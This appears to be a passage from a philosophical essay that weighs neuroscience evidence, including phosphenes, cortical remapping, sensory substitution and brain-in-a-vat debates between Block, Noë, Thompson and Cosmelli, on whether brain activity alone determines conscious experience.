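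This is a difficulty for those theories, but silence is weak evidence that an area is irrelevant. Almost half of the sites in the visual network were also silent, even though the visual cortex is involved in seeing. Murphey and Maunsell (2009) found in *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas* that the chance of noticing stimulation of a visual area depends on the area's place in the order of processing. The patients in the Stanford study were also resting, and stimulating a silent area during a difficult task might have had measurable effects.

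### A man whose sight partly returned

A case from the same Spanish trial that produced the 96-electrode results raised a question about how complete the participants' blindness is. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who lost his sight when the blood supply to both optic nerves failed. He could not perceive light before the trial, and surgeons implanted his electrodes almost four years after he went blind.

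Two days after the operation, during the first stimulation experiments, he said he could see lights and movement in front of him. The researchers suspected phosphenes, which often increase after such an implant, and tried to reassure him, but he insisted that he could see. One researcher then moved their arms into various positions, and he described the positions correctly every time.

His sight continued to improve in tests with the electrodes switched off. He became able to read large letters, though he was still blind by the World Health Organization's definition. His sight declined somewhat after surgeons removed the array, but 18 months later it was still much better than before the implant.

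Nobody knows why this happened. People with this condition sometimes recover on their own, but rarely more than two or three months after the damage. Stimulation, the hours of visual training, or both may have helped surviving connections work again. Of the four people in the trial, he was the only one whose sight improved and the only one with a pupil that still reacted slightly to light, so some fibers in his optic nerve had probably survived.

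A person who sees nothing may therefore still have a faint connection between eye and brain. A few surviving fibers in the optic nerve would not explain the results of the phosphene experiments, because the phosphenes came with the current and appeared where the position of the electrodes predicted. But the surviving connection is a reason for caution about any later improvement in a participant's sight, which may not come from the prosthesis.

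The participants had also seen normally for many years. The woman with 96 electrodes went blind at about 41, and the woman in the 1996 study at about 20. Their visual cortex had developed with working eyes, so their phosphenes leave open Wundt's question about people who have never seen. In some blind people who read Braille, stimulating the visual cortex produces feelings in the fingers instead of light. The implants do show that a person can have a visual sensation without any input from the eyes at that moment.

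### How much of the brain a phosphene needs

Electrical stimulation does not show that activity in a small patch of visual cortex is enough for a sensation of light, because the current spreads beyond the electrode. Winawer and Parvizi estimate that, at the strengths doctors ordinarily use, it can directly affect up to a square centimeter of cortex. The affected neurons then send signals to other areas. For this reason, Winawer and Parvizi say their results do not bear on whether activity in V1 alone is critical for visual awareness.

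Finer electrodes would not show whether activity in V1 alone can produce an experience, because to report a phosphene, a person has to notice it, remember it and speak or press a button, which involves areas far from V1. If activity confined to one patch produced an experience, the person could not report it. Neuroscientists disagree about whether activity in the sensory areas is enough for seeing when the rest of the brain is in a suitable state, or whether prefrontal areas must also take part. Raccah and colleagues add that an area might be necessary only because it keeps the brain running, as blood flow does.

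Every phosphene on record also comes from someone who was alive and awake. In 1802 Giovanni Aldini applied current to the exposed brain of a decapitated prisoner. According to Koch, a jaw quivered and an eye opened. The current could still move muscles, but the prisoner could no longer report any flashes of light.

The evidence from implants in blind people is also limited. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists three recent cortical devices that researchers have tested in a total of twelve people. Together with the much larger studies of epilepsy patients, this evidence is enough to support the argument's second step, because the basic result has recurred for more than half a century with different electrodes and different causes of blindness. A sense organ is unnecessary at the moment of experience, but no experiment has shown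 that any single area of the brain is sufficient by itself, since the rest of a living brain was there to respond in every case.

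## When the same area of cortex gives a different sensation

Helmholtz and du Bois-Reymond thought the senses produce different kinds of sensation because their nerves end in different parts of the brain. If they were right, an area of cortex should keep producing the same kind of sensation even when its signals come from an unusual source.

The philosophers Hurley and Noë (2003), in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, devised a scheme for testing this. Suppose input A normally goes to area 1 of the cortex and produces an A-feeling, while input B goes to area 2 and produces a B-feeling. Area 2 then loses input B and starts receiving input A. If the person now has the B-feeling, area 2 has kept its old quality, which Hurley and Noë call cortical dominance. If the person has the A-feeling, area 2 has taken on the quality of its new source, which they call cortical deference.

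They apply the scheme to four main cases:

| Case | New input (A) | Area it reaches (2) | Resulting sensation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom arm | touch on the face | arm region of the touch cortex | touch on the missing arm, as well as on the face | dominance |
| Colored hearing | spoken words | color region of the visual cortex | color, as well as sound | dominance |
| Rewired ferrets | light | auditory cortex | unknown, but the animals respond as they do to light | deference |
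| Blind Braille readers | touch on the fingers | visual cortex | touch | deference |

Each verdict assumes that the new input reaches the area and that the person or animal has the sensation. Later research has cast doubt on both.

### A touch on the face, felt in a missing hand

The touch cortex contains a map of the body in which the hand lies next to the face. In monkeys that had lost the nerve supply from an arm, the hand region responded to touch on the chin. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and others then described a few amputees who felt a touch on the face in their phantom hand, the missing hand that many amputees still feel. For some, hot water on the face felt warm in the phantom, and touches on neighboring spots of the face were felt in neighboring fingers. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* (2014) gives the usual explanation, that signals from the face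 had spread into the hand region. *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination* (2017) reports that 8 of 19 people with a missing hand or arm felt something similar when a researcher brushed their face.

Amoruso, Terhune and colleagues (2023), in *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation*, suspected that experimenters had influenced such reports. They taped vibrating motors to ten places on the bodies of 18 amputees, 19 people born with one hand and 22 people with two hands. They told everyone that some vibrations would excite a newly discovered type of nerve fiber and might cause a second sensation, most commonly in a hand. They also said that a red circle on a screen meant this was likely and a grey circle meant it was unlikely. The fiber was made up, and the same mix of vibrations followed both circles.

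About two-thirds of the participants reported at least one extra sensation in a hand, more often after a red circle. Amputees reported these sensations no more often than the other groups, and not significantly more often in the phantom than in the remaining hand. People born with one hand also reported touches on the hand they had never had, which suggests that some participants said what they thought the researchers expected. The effect may still occur in some amputees, since one participant reported the classic pattern and, when the vibrations were on the face, amputees' reports leaned slightly towards the phantom.

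Brain scans cast doubt on whether the supposed invasion happens. Earlier researchers compared amputees with other people, so they could not know what each amputee's map had looked like before the amputation. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before and after a planned amputation, and followed one of them for five years. During the scans, the participants pursed their lips and tapped individual fingers, or tried to tap their phantom fingers after the amputation.

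Moving the phantom fingers activated almost the same map as moving the real ones had. A computer program trained on the earlier scans to tell the fingers apart could also tell the phantom fingers apart, with an accuracy of 67% to 90% across the participants' final scans. Activity from the lips did not spread into the hand region. Three people is a small sample, and the task involved movement instead of touch. But 26 other amputees had similar maps, on average more than 23 years after losing a hand or arm. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) had also reported maps of individual fingers decades after amputation.

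In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) explain how a stable map can look like a changed one. Researchers often assign each spot of cortex to whichever body part activates it most. If a hand is missing, its area can be assigned to another body part that had always activated it weakly. In one study, researchers numbed a finger with an injection, and the neighboring fingers appeared to take over its area. But the same thing happened when they left that finger out of their analysis of the scans from before the injection.

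If Makin and Krakauer are right, the phantom arm is not a clear case of dominance, because signals from the face may never have taken over the hand region. Phantom sensations would come from a hand region that still functions as a hand region. They also describe a person with paralysis in all four limbs and no feeling in the hand. Electrical current in the hand region of their cortex produced a sensation of touch only in that hand. The region therefore still produced its original kind of sensation without its usual input, although no other body part had replaced that input.

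### Words that have colors

In synaesthesia, an ordinary stimulus regularly produces a second, unusual sensation. People with colored hearing might see yellow whenever they hear the word "Wednesday". In a 2002 imaging study that Hurley and Noë cite, spoken words activated a color region of the visual cortex in people with colored hearing, but not in other people. Signals from the ear seem to reach this region and produce a sensation of color, which would be dominance across two senses. Unlike in the basic scheme, the region still gets its normal input from the eyes.

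People who report these colors actually see them. In one test, researchers arranged 5s into a shape and surrounded them with 2s drawn as mirror images of the 5s. People who see numerals in color saw the shape immediately, but other people could not see it.

But synaesthetic colors differ slightly from ordinary ones. If a letter has a synaesthetic color, seeing it slows people down when they name a patch of a different color. A letter that flashes too briefly for them to notice has no such effect. This suggests that the color arises only after the brain has recognized the letter. Hurley and Noë acknowledge that unusual connections may not cause synaesthesia, so their verdict of dominance is provisional.

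### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibers from the retina connected to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to the cortex. The auditory cortex therefore developed with input from the eyes. By adulthood, some of its cells responded to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the area contained a map of visual space.

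To find out how the animals interpreted this input, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds presented to the normal side. Then they showed a light in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served. The ferrets responded as they had learned to for lights. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals became much worse at detecting the light, but not at detecting sounds.

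This is some evidence of deference, because if the light had sounded like a tone, the ferrets would more naturally have given the response for sounds. But a ferret cannot report what it feels. Ned Block suggested to Hurley and Noë that the auditory cortex might have taken over the function of vision without taking on its felt quality. Makin and Krakauer add that the task only required the animals to detect a light. Sur's group had suggested that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on any input, so the auditory cortex may not have needed a new ability.

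In a 2009 book, Noë went further, concluding from the ferrets that experience can vary even when the underlying neural activity stays the same. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objects in *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010) that the rewiring changed the internal structure of the auditory cortex. The evidence supports Aizawa, because the cells responded to new things and the connections between them came to resemble those of the visual cortex. The ferrets show that one area of cortex can support different activity, not that the same activity can support different experiences.

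However, the rewired area kept its connections with other auditory areas and formed no new ones with the visual cortex, so such connections cannot explain its behavior.

### Touch sensations from the visual cortex

Blind people provide better evidence than ferrets because they can say what they feel. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. In 1997 Cohen and colleagues disrupted this activity with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses a magnetic pulse from a coil outside the head to induce a current in the brain. The readers made more mistakes and reported missing dots, extra dots or dots that made no sense. TMS to the visual cortex did not affect sighted people's sense of touch. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (2013) describes a blind expert reader who completely lost the ability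 to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex had become a touch area. TMS there disrupted reading more than TMS over the reading hand's region of the touch cortex, which is strange if the touch cortex still does most of the processing of touch. TMS over the visual cortex can also impair blind people's processing of word meanings, so it may have interfered with language instead of touch. And some children born with dense cataracts could see as soon as surgeons removed the cataracts, even at age 12, and experienced ordinary visual illusions, so their visual cortex had evidently kept its capacity for sight.

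In a later experiment, reported in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008), Ptito and colleagues delivered single pulses across the visual cortex and asked people what they felt. Blindfolded sighted people reported only phosphenes (perceived flashes of light). Some of the people who had been blind from an early age felt touch in their fingers, and where they felt it depended on which part of the visual cortex the pulse reached. Problems with reading do not explain these results.

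In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006) studied people who had trained with a tongue display, which converts camera images into electric pulses on the tongue. When the researchers stimulated the visual cortex of blind users, some felt touch on the tongue. Sighted people who had trained blindfolded did not, even though they used the display equally well, so skill with the display was not enough to produce the effect.

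One could still argue that the feeling of touch arises in the touch cortex. Blindness may strengthen the connections between the visual cortex and the touch cortex, and the visual cortex might then only pass signals to the touch cortex, which would produce the sensation. People's reports of what they feel cannot rule this out.

Touch can also make blind people see light. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* (2011) describes 18 blind people who spent three months learning to identify shapes with a device that stimulated their skin. Seven of them began to see flashes of light that matched the touches. Touch activated the visual cortex only in these seven. In Hurley and Noë's terms, this is dominance, even though the input and the cortical area are the same as in the Braille readers.

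The age at which a person goes blind may explain some of this variation. The people who received brain implants had seen for many years and still saw light, while the people who felt touch had been blind from an early age. Hurley and Noë consider the idea that an area defers if the rerouting happens early and dominates if it happens late. But synaesthesia usually begins as early as people can remember, and it seems to be a case of dominance. They also argue that even if the idea were correct, it would not explain why age matters.

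### Patterns of movement and sensation

Hurley and Noë's own explanation draws on sensory substitution, in which a device conveys through one sense what people normally perceive through another. In experiments by the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita, blind people wore a camera that activated vibrators or electrodes on their back or thigh. At first they felt only the stimulation on their skin. After practice, sometimes only a few minutes, they reported objects at a distance, some partly hidden behind others. This happened only if they controlled the camera themselves. Signals from the skin still went to the touch cortex, so no nerves had changed their route.

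According to Hurley and Noë, the important change was in how sensations depended on movement. When a person walks towards a tree, its image gets larger, and when they turn left, it moves to the right. Closing their eyes removes the image but doesn't affect the sound of the leaves. Each sense has its own pattern of such changes, and the camera made touch sensations follow the pattern of vision. Hurley and Noë propose that people learn to use these patterns, and that this practical knowledge gives each sense its quality.

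On this account, an area should defer when rerouting changes the pattern and the person can explore the new one. It should dominate when the new input "dangles", meaning that the input has little connection with the person's movements or other senses. Hurley and Noë use this idea to explain phantom arms. An experimenter usually strokes the amputee's face, so the amputee's own movements make no difference to the sensation. Hurley and Noë predict that if amputees stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror, the sensation in the phantom would give way to an ordinary feeling of touch on the face. But if Amoruso and colleagues are right about the role of suggestion, there may be much less to explain.

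Synaesthesia is a more serious problem for the account. People with colored hearing have a lifetime of speaking, listening and moving around in which to learn the relevant patterns, but they still see colors. Hurley and Noë suggest these colors may dangle too, but admit they have no developed explanation.

It is also unclear whether Bach-y-Rita's participants had experiences with a visual quality. Hurley and Noë point to structural similarities with vision, such as near objects hiding far ones, but note that trained users may still feel the stimulation on their skin if they attend to it. Someone could perceive a tree at a distance through their skin without anything looking green.

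Experiments with goggles that swap left and right raise a similar difficulty. James Taylor reported in 1962 that after intensive practice, a wearer came to see things on their correct sides. The change was piecemeal, and after a lot of cycling in the goggles, buildings looked normal while the writing on them was still reversed. The psychologist Charles Harris argued that vision had not changed. He thought the wearer's sense of where their limbs were had shifted to match the reversed view, which had merely become familiar. Hurley and Noë favor Taylor's interpretation, but point out that on either view some sensation changed even though the nerves still followed the same routes.

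As Hurley and Noë say, none of this requires experience to depend on anything outside the brain, and their claim is about explanation. Rerouting can change the properties of neural activity, even in single cells, so an area that defers may be in a different state from one that dominates. Two people in exactly the same brain state could still have the same experience. Deference is therefore consistent with the argument's third step, that brain activity fixes the sensation.

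### Why location is not enough

The same kind of magnetic pulse to the visual cortex makes one person see a flash and another feel a touch on a finger. The location of the stimulated area therefore does not by itself determine what a person will feel. Even if the touch cortex is also involved in the second case, one would need to know how the two areas are connected to predict the sensation.

This finding also counts against the idea that Hering's special substances are in the brain. If the visual cortex contained one for light, exciting that area should make everyone see light. Early blindness might change the substance, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it does. The ferret experiments suggest another explanation, because changing the input was enough to alter how cells in the auditory cortex responded and connected with one another. That favors the view that differences between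 sensations come from patterns of activity. As with phosphenes, it does not show that neurons are unnecessary.

The relevant pattern probably extends beyond a single area. Makin and Krakauer describe a region of the visual cortex that responds when sighted people see bodies and when blind people recognize body parts by touch. If the region performs the same computation in both groups, that computation cannot by itself explain why one group sees a hand and the other feels it. So if the pattern determines the sensation, it must also include where the region's signals come from and how the region interacts with the rest of the brain.

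## Does experience depend on the brain alone?

If a sensation depends on how an area of cortex interacts with the rest of the brain, it might also depend on how the brain interacts with the rest of the body. The argument's third step is that brain activity determines the sensation, which would mean that the body matters only through its effects on the brain. People often express this step by saying that sensations "arise in the brain", but that phrase has at least three meanings.

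### A pain in the foot

Suppose a brick lands on someone's foot. Nerves carry signals up the leg and spinal cord, brain activity changes, and the person feels pain in the foot. Saying that the pain arises in the brain could mean that brain activity is the last cause in a chain that began with the brick. It could mean that the pain is the brain activity itself. Or it could mean that the person feels the pain as located in the brain.

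The phrase is false as a claim about where the person feels the pain, since they feel it in the foot. Even when a current stimulated the Stanford patient's touch cortex directly, the patient felt tingling in the fingers, and amputees feel pain where they no longer have a limb. Where a sensation seems to be located is part of what it is like, but it is a poor guide to where the underlying process takes place.

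Felt location may depend on the body. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, imagines someone who is deaf and blind, cannot move and has no sense of posture or movement, but still has normal feeling in the skin. Noë suspects that if a warm spoon touched this person's thigh, they would feel warmth but would not feel it on the thigh. The nearest real case is Ian Waterman, who lost touch and the sense of bodily position from the neck down after an illness, and learned to control his limbs by watching them. He can still tell that heat is on his leg, though he can't tell where the leg is without looking. Noë thinks that someone would lose the ability to tell which part of the body is warm only if their sensations had no familiar connection with movement. No such person is known, so this remains a guess.

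Brain stimulation directly supports only the claim that brain activity causes experience. When a neurologist applies a current to a patient's brain and the patient's fingers tingle, the change in the brain causes the tingling and the fingers play no part. We would expect this whether the tingling consisted in brain activity, consisted in some larger process that includes the rest of the living body, or was a non-physical effect of brain activity, as some dualists believe. Finding the neural correlate of an experience, the smallest set of neural events sufficient for it given certain background conditions, would also leave these possibilities open. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers treats how to find the correlates and whether consciousness is reducible to them as separate questions.

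The third step requires only that the brain activity be enough for the pain. This is a stronger claim than that the activity is a cause of the pain, but it doesn't require that the pain consist in the activity.

### Block's brain-only view

Philosophers distinguish what causes a thing from what constitutes it, or makes it up. Roberts (2017), in *Phenomenological constraints*, illustrates the difference with a tornado. Converging pressure fronts and moist air explain how the tornado formed. The tornado consists of rotating air, and this rotation explains why it can lift a roof. The fronts came before the tornado, but the air must keep rotating for the tornado to exist.

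Ned Block thinks that the body can help cause an experience, but that nothing outside the brain is part of the experience's minimal sufficient condition. Thompson and Cosmelli quote this position in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* from his 2005 review of a book by Noë. A condition is sufficient if it guarantees the experience, and minimal if removing any part of it would lose that guarantee. The present state of the whole solar system might be sufficient for a reader's headache, but Neptune is not part of the minimal condition. In Block's view, a person may need a body and years of moving around to get their brain into a certain state, but once the brain is in that state, the experience occurs.

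Block has in mind a guarantee that would hold in any possible world. The six-step argument requires only that brain activity be sufficient for experience under the actual laws of nature.

Not all brain activity contributes to experience in the same way. *Two neural correlates of consciousness* (Block, 2005) uses the example of seeing motion. People can no longer see things move after damage on both sides of the brain to a region that probably includes the visual area MT/V5. Magnetic pulses to MT/V5 make people see moving flashes of light, known as phosphenes. When Pascual-Leone and Walsh added a second pulse to V1, the primary visual cortex, 5 to 45 milliseconds after the first, people said their phosphenes were mostly stationary. Signals take about that long to travel back from MT/V5 to V1, so seeing motion probably requires activity to loop between the two areas.

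Block says nobody would expect this loop to produce an experience by itself in a bottle. He therefore distinguishes the total neural correlate, which is sufficient for the experience, from the core neural correlate, which is the part that makes it an experience of motion rather than, for example, of a face. For seeing motion, the loop is probably the core correlate, and the rest of the total correlate enables the person to have the experience.

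Block suggests working out what the total correlate includes by asking how much of a normal brain one could remove without ending the experience. He thinks one could remove at least the areas that make experiences available for memory, reasoning and report. Nakamura and Mishkin removed frontal, parietal and upper temporal areas from one hemisphere of monkeys' brains and cut off visual input to the other hemisphere. The monkeys stopped responding to what was in front of them, at least for a time. But if the emotional system on the damaged side was intact, their eyes and heads still moved as if they were looking around, whereas monkeys without V1 stare fixedly.

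Eye movements are weak evidence of experience. The monkeys also kept their bodies, so the experiment could not show that a brain without a body is enough for experience. At most, it could show which parts of the brain an animal can do without.

Thompson and Cosmelli take Block to identify the minimal sufficient condition for experience with the core correlate. But by Block's own definition, the core is sufficient only with supporting activity in the rest of the brain. His view is more plausible as a claim that the total correlate, whatever it includes, lies entirely inside the skull.

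### Two brains without bodies

Block illustrates his view by imagining that particles drifting in space happen to form a brain in exactly the same state as the brain of a person looking at a tomato. He holds that this brain would have an experience with the same felt quality of redness, though it would not be an experience *of* that tomato, because the brain has never had any contact with one.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger explains what a neural correlate is with a more familiar example, a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat. Philosophers usually use this example to ask how anyone can know that there is an outside world. Metzinger argues that if all the properties of the correlate are fixed, so is the experience, and that an "appropriately stimulated brain in a vat" could have exactly the experience that someone has while reading his book.

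Neither example is evidence, because nobody has observed such a brain. But both show what the brain-only view implies, which gives its opponents a specific claim to reject.

### Perceiving as something the whole animal does

Noë is the best-known of these opponents. He starts with the example of a blind person who finds their way around a cluttered room by tapping with a cane. The person perceives the room bit by bit, by moving and noticing what happens. Noë holds that all perception, including vision, works this way. His "enactive" view is that perceiving is a skilled activity of the whole animal that draws on practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. He and Hurley appealed to this same knowledge to explain why rerouted areas of cortex sometimes defer to their new input.

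Noë claims that bodily skill is part of perceiving. On the ordinary view, movement affects what people see but isn't part of seeing, just as carrying a camera to a good spot isn't part of the photograph. Since only a creature with a suitable body could have the necessary skill, Noë concludes that perceiving as we do requires a body like ours.

Some of Noë's evidence comes from people who received sensory signals but could not use them. When one man's bandages were removed after a cataract operation, he heard a voice, turned towards it and saw a "blur". He realized that the blur must be a face only because he knew that voices come from faces. Noë calls this experiential blindness, in which a person has visual sensations but cannot yet see with them. Noë admits that the man's sensations may have been abnormal after years without use, and relies more on experiments with goggles that shift or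 reverse the image. The light entering the wearer's eyes is sharp and full of information, but at first walls seem to slant and houses seem to topple as the wearer moves.

Noë also cites a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who harnessed two kittens to a carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both received the same visual stimulation. Only the kitten that walked developed normal depth perception. Finally, an image held still on the retina soon fades from view, which suggests that people would go blind if their eyes stopped moving altogether.

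### Is movement a cause of seeing or a part of it?

Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, accepts that movement often affects perception but denies that movement is ever part of perception. Similarly, a security light with a motion sensor comes on only when something moves, but the movement is not part of the light. Images that move with the eye fade from view, which might show the same kind of dependence. People see such an image at first, and Prinz suggests that the visual system later ignores it because things that move with the eye are usually specks of dust or the eye's own blood vessels.

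Prinz finds the other evidence no better. The kitten from the basket could see when the researchers released it, since it walked around and responded to objects, though clumsily. Its trouble with ledges and with guiding its paws may show only that it had never learned what the things it saw meant for its body. Prinz says that nobody replicated the result and that infants whose muscles are too weak for normal movement understand visual space as well as other infants do. He also denies that people in distorting goggles are blind in any sense, since they use what they see to correct their aim when they throw things.

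Prinz's simplest objection is that two perfumes can smell different even if a person sniffs them in the same way and likes them equally. If sensations differed only because of the movements that go with them, some movement should differ between the two perfumes, but it is hard to think of one.

Paralysis is a more direct test, because paralyzed people can see. Noë replies that people with quadriplegia can move their eyes and heads, and still have a practical grasp of how movement would change what they see. Aizawa (2010) objects in *Consciousness* that quadriplegia is not complete paralysis. He cites research on volunteers who were awake while a drug blocked the signals from their nerves to their muscles, and patients who became conscious under general anesthesia. Locked-in syndrome, in which people can appear unconscious but are not, raises the same problem for Noë's reply.

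Aizawa finds some passages in Noë's work that suggest perception requires actual movement, and others that suggest it requires only knowledge of what movement would do. In a 2007 passage, for example, Noë denies that action is necessary for qualia. If perception requires movement, complete paralysis should end it, and apparently it doesn't. If perception requires only knowledge, paralysis is no problem, but Noë's view is then much closer to Block's. A paralyzed person's brain presumably stores the knowledge, so a brain in the same state might perceive without a body. Noë could insist that only a creature with a body can have bodily skills, but a body may be needed only to acquire them.

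Noë has another argument, which does not depend on movement. Driving requires an engine, but an engine is enough only if it is in a car that is the right way up. Likewise, brain activity might be enough for experience only in the right surroundings. Kiverstein and Farina, in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, add a related question from Hurley. Most scientists think that experience depends on patterns of activity across many neurons, not on features of single cells. If so, and if the brain constantly interacts with the body and the world, why should the relevant pattern stop at the skull?

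Prinz answers that brain stimulation has already shown brain activity to be sufficient. Penfield produced different experiences, including vivid episodes of songs and conversations, by stimulating different places in his patients' brains. The surgeon, the electrode and the room stayed the same, and only the active neurons changed with the experience. This is a good argument about what distinguishes one experience from another, which Block calls the core correlate. It does not show that the brain is enough by itself, because the patients also had bodies, and something that stays the same throughout an experiment can still be necessary.

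Dreams are a stronger objection to Noë's view. A dreamer can see colors and shapes with closed eyes, and can seem to run while lying still. Noë grants that some experiences may depend on the brain alone, but argues that dreams differ in content from waking perception. Prinz thinks they differ mainly in having incoherent plots, and asks why, if the brain is enough for some experiences, it should not be enough for all. He says the matter would be settled in Noë's favor if something outside the brain changed and the experience changed too, while the brain stayed exactly the same. No experimenter could hold a whole brain constant, but Noë does not offer even a plausible example of such a case.

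The two sides disagree less about simple sensations than they appear to. Noë allows that his motionless person would feel warmth and that the man with the cataracts had visual sensations, but he says both lack perception of how things are around them. A phosphene is also a simple sensation, so someone could accept much of what Noë says about perceiving a room and still think that brain activity determines the experience of a flash of light. Noë extends his account to the experience of color, but there he faces the problem of the perfumes, since it is not obvious that people move differently when they look at red than when they look at green.

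### What it would take to keep a brain in a vat

Thompson and Cosmelli defend an enactive view that focuses more on what makes a creature conscious at all than on what makes an experience one of red or of motion. They hypothesize that consciousness requires an organism, a self-sustaining system of neural and other parts. The evidence from paralysis does not count against this view, because a paralyzed person is still an organism. To support their hypothesis, they take the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment literally and ask how an engineer would build the vat.

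The brain would need a casing to replace the skull, filled with fluid to carry away cellular waste. It would also need blood, or something chemically similar. Even a small drop in supply quickly affects the mind, as when someone stands up too fast and feels dizzy. The flow would have to vary, because active neurons need more blood than inactive ones, and vessels throughout the brain adjust to local demand from moment to moment. The apparatus would therefore have to be as sophisticated as a real network of blood vessels. It would also need a pump and a way to replenish oxygen, glucose, salts and proteins and keep them within narrow limits.

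The brain's needs depend on its activity, much of which starts within the brain itself, so an engineer could not work out the right supply in advance. The life support would have to respond to the brain, and the brain would have to help regulate the life support, as it does the heart and lungs. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the two would have to work as a single self-regulating system, as a living body and its brain already do.

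The brain would also need something to experience. To imitate sight, a device would have to stimulate every fiber of the optic nerve in step with an imaginary scene, and update the scene whenever the brain sent a command to move the eyes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that no computer could keep up, because the possible movements and their consequences multiply too quickly. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best solution, and probably the only one, is to build artificial sense organs and limbs for the brain to control. The "vat" would then be a substitute body, and the brain inside it would be an agent in the world.

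One objection is that a brain with exactly the right inputs would behave normally, whatever apparatus supplied them. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had suggested that a brain with imitation bodily signals might have some sort of mind, but not a normal one. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro asked why the mind would not be normal if the signals were exactly the same. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that inputs do not determine what a brain does. Tiny differences in its state can grow into large ones, and most of its inputs are themselves responses to its own earlier activity. To match those inputs exactly, the apparatus would have to react as a body would to brain activity that nobody can predict. They think this is probably impossible in a world with random noise, though a rougher match might still support some kind of consciousness.

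This is a persuasive account of how hard it would be to keep a brain in the same states as an embodied twin for years. But Block claims only that a brain in a given state has a given experience, so a match lasting as long as the experience would be enough.

The account also leaves open what counts as part of the brain. Besides neurons, the skull contains glial cells, which may be critical for forming memories, and immune cells, which are involved in signaling linked to mood and pain. Thompson and Cosmelli point out that nobody knows which of these cells a vat would have to contain, so they doubt that people who imagine a conscious brain in a vat know what they are imagining.

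In a later chapter, Prinz defends the brain-only view by observing that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity matches experience in content and timing, and that people can still feel pain in a limb after losing it. Thompson and Cosmelli respond that the studies that match brain activity to experience use people who are already awake and conscious, so they cannot show what makes a person conscious in the first place. They are right, but this gives no positive reason to think experience also depends on the body. The evidence they cite about consciousness as a whole concerns the brainstem and other deep areas, which help regulate the body but are still part of the brain.

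In the other reply, the philosopher Andy Clark suggests that experience may depend on groups of neurons firing together with millisecond precision. The rest of the body is too slow for this, so it could influence experience but not be part of the mechanism. Thompson and Cosmelli object that light passes through the eye much faster than neurons can coordinate their activity, and that the background state of being awake changes slowly. Clark's argument depends on experience requiring such precise timing, which he offers only as a plausible supposition.

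### Would an artificial body count against the brain-only view?

Even if Thompson and Cosmelli are right that any working vat would amount to a body, the body might support experience without being part of it. An electric kettle boils only while a power station supplies it, but the power station is not part of the boiling. Block can agree that a brain needs elaborate support to reach and maintain a certain state, and still hold that the state is enough for the experience.

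Suppose two life-support systems deliver the same chemicals and nerve signals to a brain at every moment. One has artificial organs that regulate one another as organs in a body do. The other gets the same results with completely different machinery. If the brain's experience would be the same in both, then what happens outside the brain matters only through its effects on the brain. If the experience would differ even though the brain activity was the same, then the view that experience depends on the brain alone is false.

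Thompson and Cosmelli show that a biological body and an artificial one would both have to respond quickly and flexibly to the brain, but they do not show that swapping one for the other would change the experience. The brain's need for an artificial body therefore does not by itself count against the view that experience depends on the brain alone.

They concede most of this. The same brain activity might always bring the same experience, they say, even if no brain could have that activity outside a body. They mainly conclude that if brain and body always vary together, scientists should not expect to explain consciousness by describing neurons alone. Hutto and Myin, who defend a "radical" version of enactivism, likewise say their view is compatible with experience depending on the brain alone. Roberts thinks this concession is a mistake, because enactivists describe perceiving as an interaction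 with the world, so an explanation of it should include both sides.

Thompson and Cosmelli, however, flatly deny that Block's chance brain would have experiences. They argue that neurons without their supporting cells and blood vessels could not hold together long enough to have one. Even if they could, they say, the brain would not be experiencing anything, just as a stomach going through the motions of digestion outside a body would not be digesting.

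The physical objection is reasonable against bare neurons, but Block could imagine a whole brain, including its blood vessels, forming by chance. That brain might not have to last long either, if the feedback involved in seeing motion takes only tens of milliseconds. Digestion is by definition something that happens to food, so a stomach without food cannot digest. Thompson and Cosmelli's comparison with the stomach assumes that experience is also by definition an exchange with the world, which is what they need to prove. Phosphenes suggest otherwise, since a person who sees one is not interacting with any light.

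We can still accept the third step, but mostly because nobody has found a counterexample. No experiment has separated a conscious human brain from its body, and the closest cases, such as dreaming and complete paralysis, leave the body's chemistry and circulation in place.

### What a copy would have to include

If Block is right, reproducing a person's experience in other hardware would require copying only the brain. An electronic copy would still need energy and suitable signals, but the energy could come from a power cable instead of glucose, and the copy's support system would not have to resemble a body.

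If Thompson and Cosmelli are right, a copy of the brain alone would not be enough for experience. It would also need a body, though they say explicitly that this body need only resemble ours in its functional organization, not its material. The body would have to sustain itself and control its own interactions with the world through its senses and movements. Their hypothesis therefore conflicts with the idea that an isolated brain could be conscious, but not directly with substrate independence. Whether a machine that met their description would have to be alive is a separate question.

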